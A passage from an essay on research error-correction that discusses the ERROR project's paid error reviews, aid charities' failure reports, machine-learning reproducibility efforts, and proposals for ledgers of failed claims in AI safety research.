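| Who is paid | What for | Swiss francs |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Checking a paper | up to 1,000 |
| Reviewer | Errors found, with more for serious ones | bonus of up to 2,500 |
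| Author | Answering questions and providing data | 250 |
| Author | Having only minor errors, or none | 250 more |

The project had 250,000 francs over four years for 100 planned reviews, or 2,500 francs per review. Authors had agreed to a review for only 17 (13%) of the first 134 papers the team selected. Most of the others did not reply, and some said that the data no longer existed or that they could not legally share it. Reviewers were also hard to find. Doctoral students and young researchers often have the right skills, but they may need a job from the people whose work they would criticise.

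The ERROR project's first review, of a 2018 paper by the neuroscientist Jan Wessel, found only minor errors. Wessel then ran a simulation and estimated a 96% chance that his data contained at least one more undetected error. The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders* reported another 12 reviews under way in mid-2024. But the project had published only four in total by July 2025, the most recent count available, according to co-founder Malte Elson in *The ERROR project*, a post on a statistics blog. At that rate it would finish about 11 in four years. *ERЯOR*, a 2026 talk summary by Elson, Hussey and colleagues, still lists the benefits and costs of paying for error detection among the things the project aims to estimate.

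One of the four reviews found a serious problem, in a 2018 paper by Eric Hehman and colleagues on regional racial bias and police use of lethal force. ERROR (2025) announced "a Major Error that affects a core conclusion" and recommended that the authors seek a correction. Hehman publicised the result himself, and other researchers congratulated him. One called his conduct a model response to finding problems in one's own published research. Most of the praise came from people who care about correcting errors, so it doesn't show how a hiring committee would react.

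One serious error in four papers does not show how common such errors are. The project usually needs authors' data, so it requires their consent, and authors with private doubts have the most reason to refuse. The payments do little to offset this, since authors get 250 francs less if their paper has a serious error than if it holds up.

A commenter on the blog post suspected that researchers would plant mistakes and split the bonus with a friend. Ruben Arslan, another of the project's leaders, replied that nobody would put an error in a career-defining paper and wait years for the citations that make it eligible, and that authors can't nominate their own papers. Arslan also set aside €2,500 for a bounty on his own work, which he describes in *Bug Bounty Program*. He pays more for errors in preprints than in published papers because preprints are easier to correct. That would suit alignment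 research, which has many preprints. The AI Futures Project's two $500 bounties had a similar advantage over ERROR because the authors had invited the criticism and nobody had to persuade them to take part.

### Failure reports in foreign aid

Engineers Without Borders (EWB) Canada, a development charity that works in Africa, began publishing an annual failure report in 2008, in which staff and volunteers describe what they got wrong. GiveWell (2010) commended the reports but had not reviewed the rest of the charity's work in depth. In 2011, EWB launched Admitting Failure, a website where any aid organisation could post its own stories of failure, according to developmenteducation.ie.

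The site's managing director, Ashley Good, said posting a failure was good for an organisation's reputation. ChristianWeek's *Website helps organizations learn from past failures* quotes her calling it a public way to tell the world "that you are a humble, learning organization". Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Thriving on Failure* describes one of several early stories on the site, from four nonprofits that had plenty of money and expertise but abandoned their online platform for climate campaigners within a year.

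Sánchez-Cuenca (2012) explains why most aid organisations preferred to keep quiet. Donor agencies fear taxpayers, charities fear donors, and field staff fear head office. Even the local groups meant to benefit from aid hide failures because they worry about losing next year's money. A website can't change those relationships, so an organisation that posted a failure still took a risk with its donors, while the benefit went mostly to other organisations that might avoid the same mistake.

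EWB published its own failure reports for about a decade. The latest one that is easy to find is EWB Canada's *2017 Failure Report* (2018). Its contents page lists eight stories, including five from local chapters and only one from staff, which is about the fear of taking risks. There were earlier signs of strain. The *2012 EWB Failure Report*, the fifth in the series, refers to a story by contributor Alix Krahn about her own and the organisation's "Failure to Learn from the Failure Report".

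No one appears to have published a count of the site's contributors or an account of why it lost momentum, so any explanation is partly guesswork. The most likely explanation is that no donor required or paid for contributions. The site also depended heavily on one small charity and on Good, who went on to found a consultancy on the same subject. Psychology's Loss-of-Confidence Project, which produced 13 statements, also depended on volunteers.

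### What machine learning has tried

Machine-learning researchers have had more success checking other people's papers than getting authors to withdraw their own. In 2018, Joelle Pineau, then at McGill University and Facebook, started a reproducibility challenge in which volunteers repeat the experiments in conference papers. For the 2019 NeurIPS conference, participants signed up to check 173 papers, about 12% of those accepted. Turnout was highest at universities where a professor had made the challenge a final course project. Those students received a grade for their work, a reward few other replicators receive.

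NeurIPS also asked authors that year to submit their code, but did not require it. Nearly three-quarters of accepted papers came with code, up from about half the year before. Voluntary requests usually get a much smaller response. This one probably did better because it came from the conference itself, when authors most wanted its approval.

The challenge later began working with *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a journal that can publish the reports. The challenge still doesn't attach a failed replication to the original paper. Since 2020, a workshop series called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better" has featured negative results at the large conferences, but a workshop paper carries less prestige than one in the main programme.

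Schaeffer and colleagues proposed a "Refutations and Critiques" track in 2025 to close that gap in prestige. They discussed how conferences should design it, what reviewers should look for and what could go wrong, and included an example submission about a paper that another leading conference, ICLR, had chosen for a talk that year. As of December 2026, none of the largest conferences appears to have opened such a track. The track would reward critics, and authors could in principle use it to refute their own papers. But a track full of attacks by rivals might make some authors more defensive about their old work.

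### LessWrong's review and the alignment journal

Much alignment research first appears on the forum LessWrong, which has held an annual review since December 2019. Users nominate posts from the previous calendar year, write reviews of them and vote on a ranking. Authors can review their own posts and explain what they would now change. The reviews stay attached to the original post, where later readers can see them.

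The review can easily miss failed claims. Users nominate the posts they found valuable, so a post that misled people and then dropped out of discussion may never be nominated. The review ranks posts, and a low rank can mean that a post was false, badly written or uninteresting. It also covers each year's posts only once, and some claims fail after that. Sparse autoencoders were still popular a year after many of the early posts about them.

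The Alignment Journal, which its founders announced in 2026, could attach a correction to a paper with more authority than a forum could. Its managing editors, Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel, plan to name and pay reviewers and to use AI to flag errors that software can check. They want to focus on theoretical research at first, and hope eventually to take about a month from submission to publication. Reviewers will write an abstract for each accepted paper, explaining what it contributes and what caveats apply.

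The journal's announcement contained no policy on corrections or retractions, but it promised that accepted papers will stay online even if the journal closes. In reply to readers' questions, the organisers said they had no plans to publish replications at launch. One organiser considered registered reports a low priority because theoretical work seems less vulnerable to publication bias than experimental psychology. That is reasonable for proofs, but a proof can still contain a mistake, as OpenAI's withdrawals in October 2026 showed, and later papers can depend on the faulty proof.

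The journal could solve this with little effort by using the reviewers' abstract, which is the part of the paper that most people read. If someone finds a fault after publication, the editors could add it to the caveats there, with a date. They would need to tell authors about this before the first submissions, because a rule is much harder to introduce once particular people stand to lose from it.

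### Who could require or reward a ledger

Requirements have reached far more people than rewards or appeals. But listing a failed claim is harder than registering a trial, which takes researchers little effort and happens before they know the result. It is more like posting trial results, and sponsors failed to post a fifth to a third of those even when the law required it.

Funders are in the best position to start. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is one of the largest funders of AI safety research and already pays for error detection in medicine. According to Dreger's *How to spot errors in medical research publications*, it supports the Medical Evidence Project, which began with a $900,000 grant and looks for unreliable papers that influence treatment. The funder could ask AI safety groups that apply for a renewal to list the main claims from their previous grant and report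 whether each still stands. Like the medical editors, its staff could check compliance by opening one link.

The funder could avoid punishing honest answers by promising to penalise only missing or misleading entries, and by publishing how often groups that reported failures had their funding renewed. These protections matter more in AI safety than in medicine, because a group that loses its main funder may have nowhere else to apply.

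Conferences could use the checklists that authors already complete to ask whether a paper contradicts anything the same authors have published and, if so, whether they have marked the older paper. Authors often know the answer, and the conference could require the mark before accepting the new paper. But it would have no way to make authors who have left the field correct their old papers.

Evaluators such as METR have influence over the companies that give them access, though less than an editor has over an author. They could ask a company to list the safety claims it has withdrawn since the previous evaluation, and publish the list or the company's refusal in their report. Their request would be more persuasive if they also kept public records of their own failed claims.

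### Cost, ritual and hostile readers

Cost is the most practical objection. At ERROR's planned cost per review, reviewing about 300 papers would cost $900,000, which a large funder could afford but a small research group could not. Authors can check their own work for less money, but dealing with outside reports now takes more work. In November 2026 the computer scientist Donald Knuth, famous for paying small rewards to readers who find mistakes in his books, temporarily stopped accepting error reports. Readers were using AI to produce them faster than he could check them, according to Newsroom America (2026).

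One reader suggested that the Alignment Journal ask authors for a deposit, which would go to the reviewers if they rejected the paper as junk. A ledger's owner might discourage bad-faith error reports the same way, returning the deposit for any report made in good faith. Even a small deposit would deter some honest critics, so the owner should waive it for people who have found real errors before.

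The second danger is that people will treat the ledger as a ritual and admit only harmless failures, such as a badly planned event. The balance between chapters and staff in EWB's list of eight stories is what one would expect if this happened there, but it doesn't prove that it did. If the funder chooses which claims a group reviews, it could start with those that persuaded it to make the grant.

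Opponents can also use a ledger to discredit the field. AI safety researchers ask governments to act on forecasts and early evidence, and a lobbyist could quote ten admitted errors without mentioning the hundred claims that held up. Climate scientists have faced similar attacks. In January 2010, the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, admitted that its 2007 report had no good basis for stating that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. Opponents of climate policy used the mistake to attack the whole report, which ran to thousands of pages.

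The panel kept no ledger of its errors, and staying quiet about them did not protect it. Critics found the mistake first, and only two months earlier the panel's chairman had dismissed an Indian government study that contradicted the claim as "voodoo science". If the panel had corrected the claim itself earlier, opponents could still have quoted the correction, but they could not have accused the panel of ignoring the evidence. In 2011 the panel adopted a formal procedure for handling possible errors.
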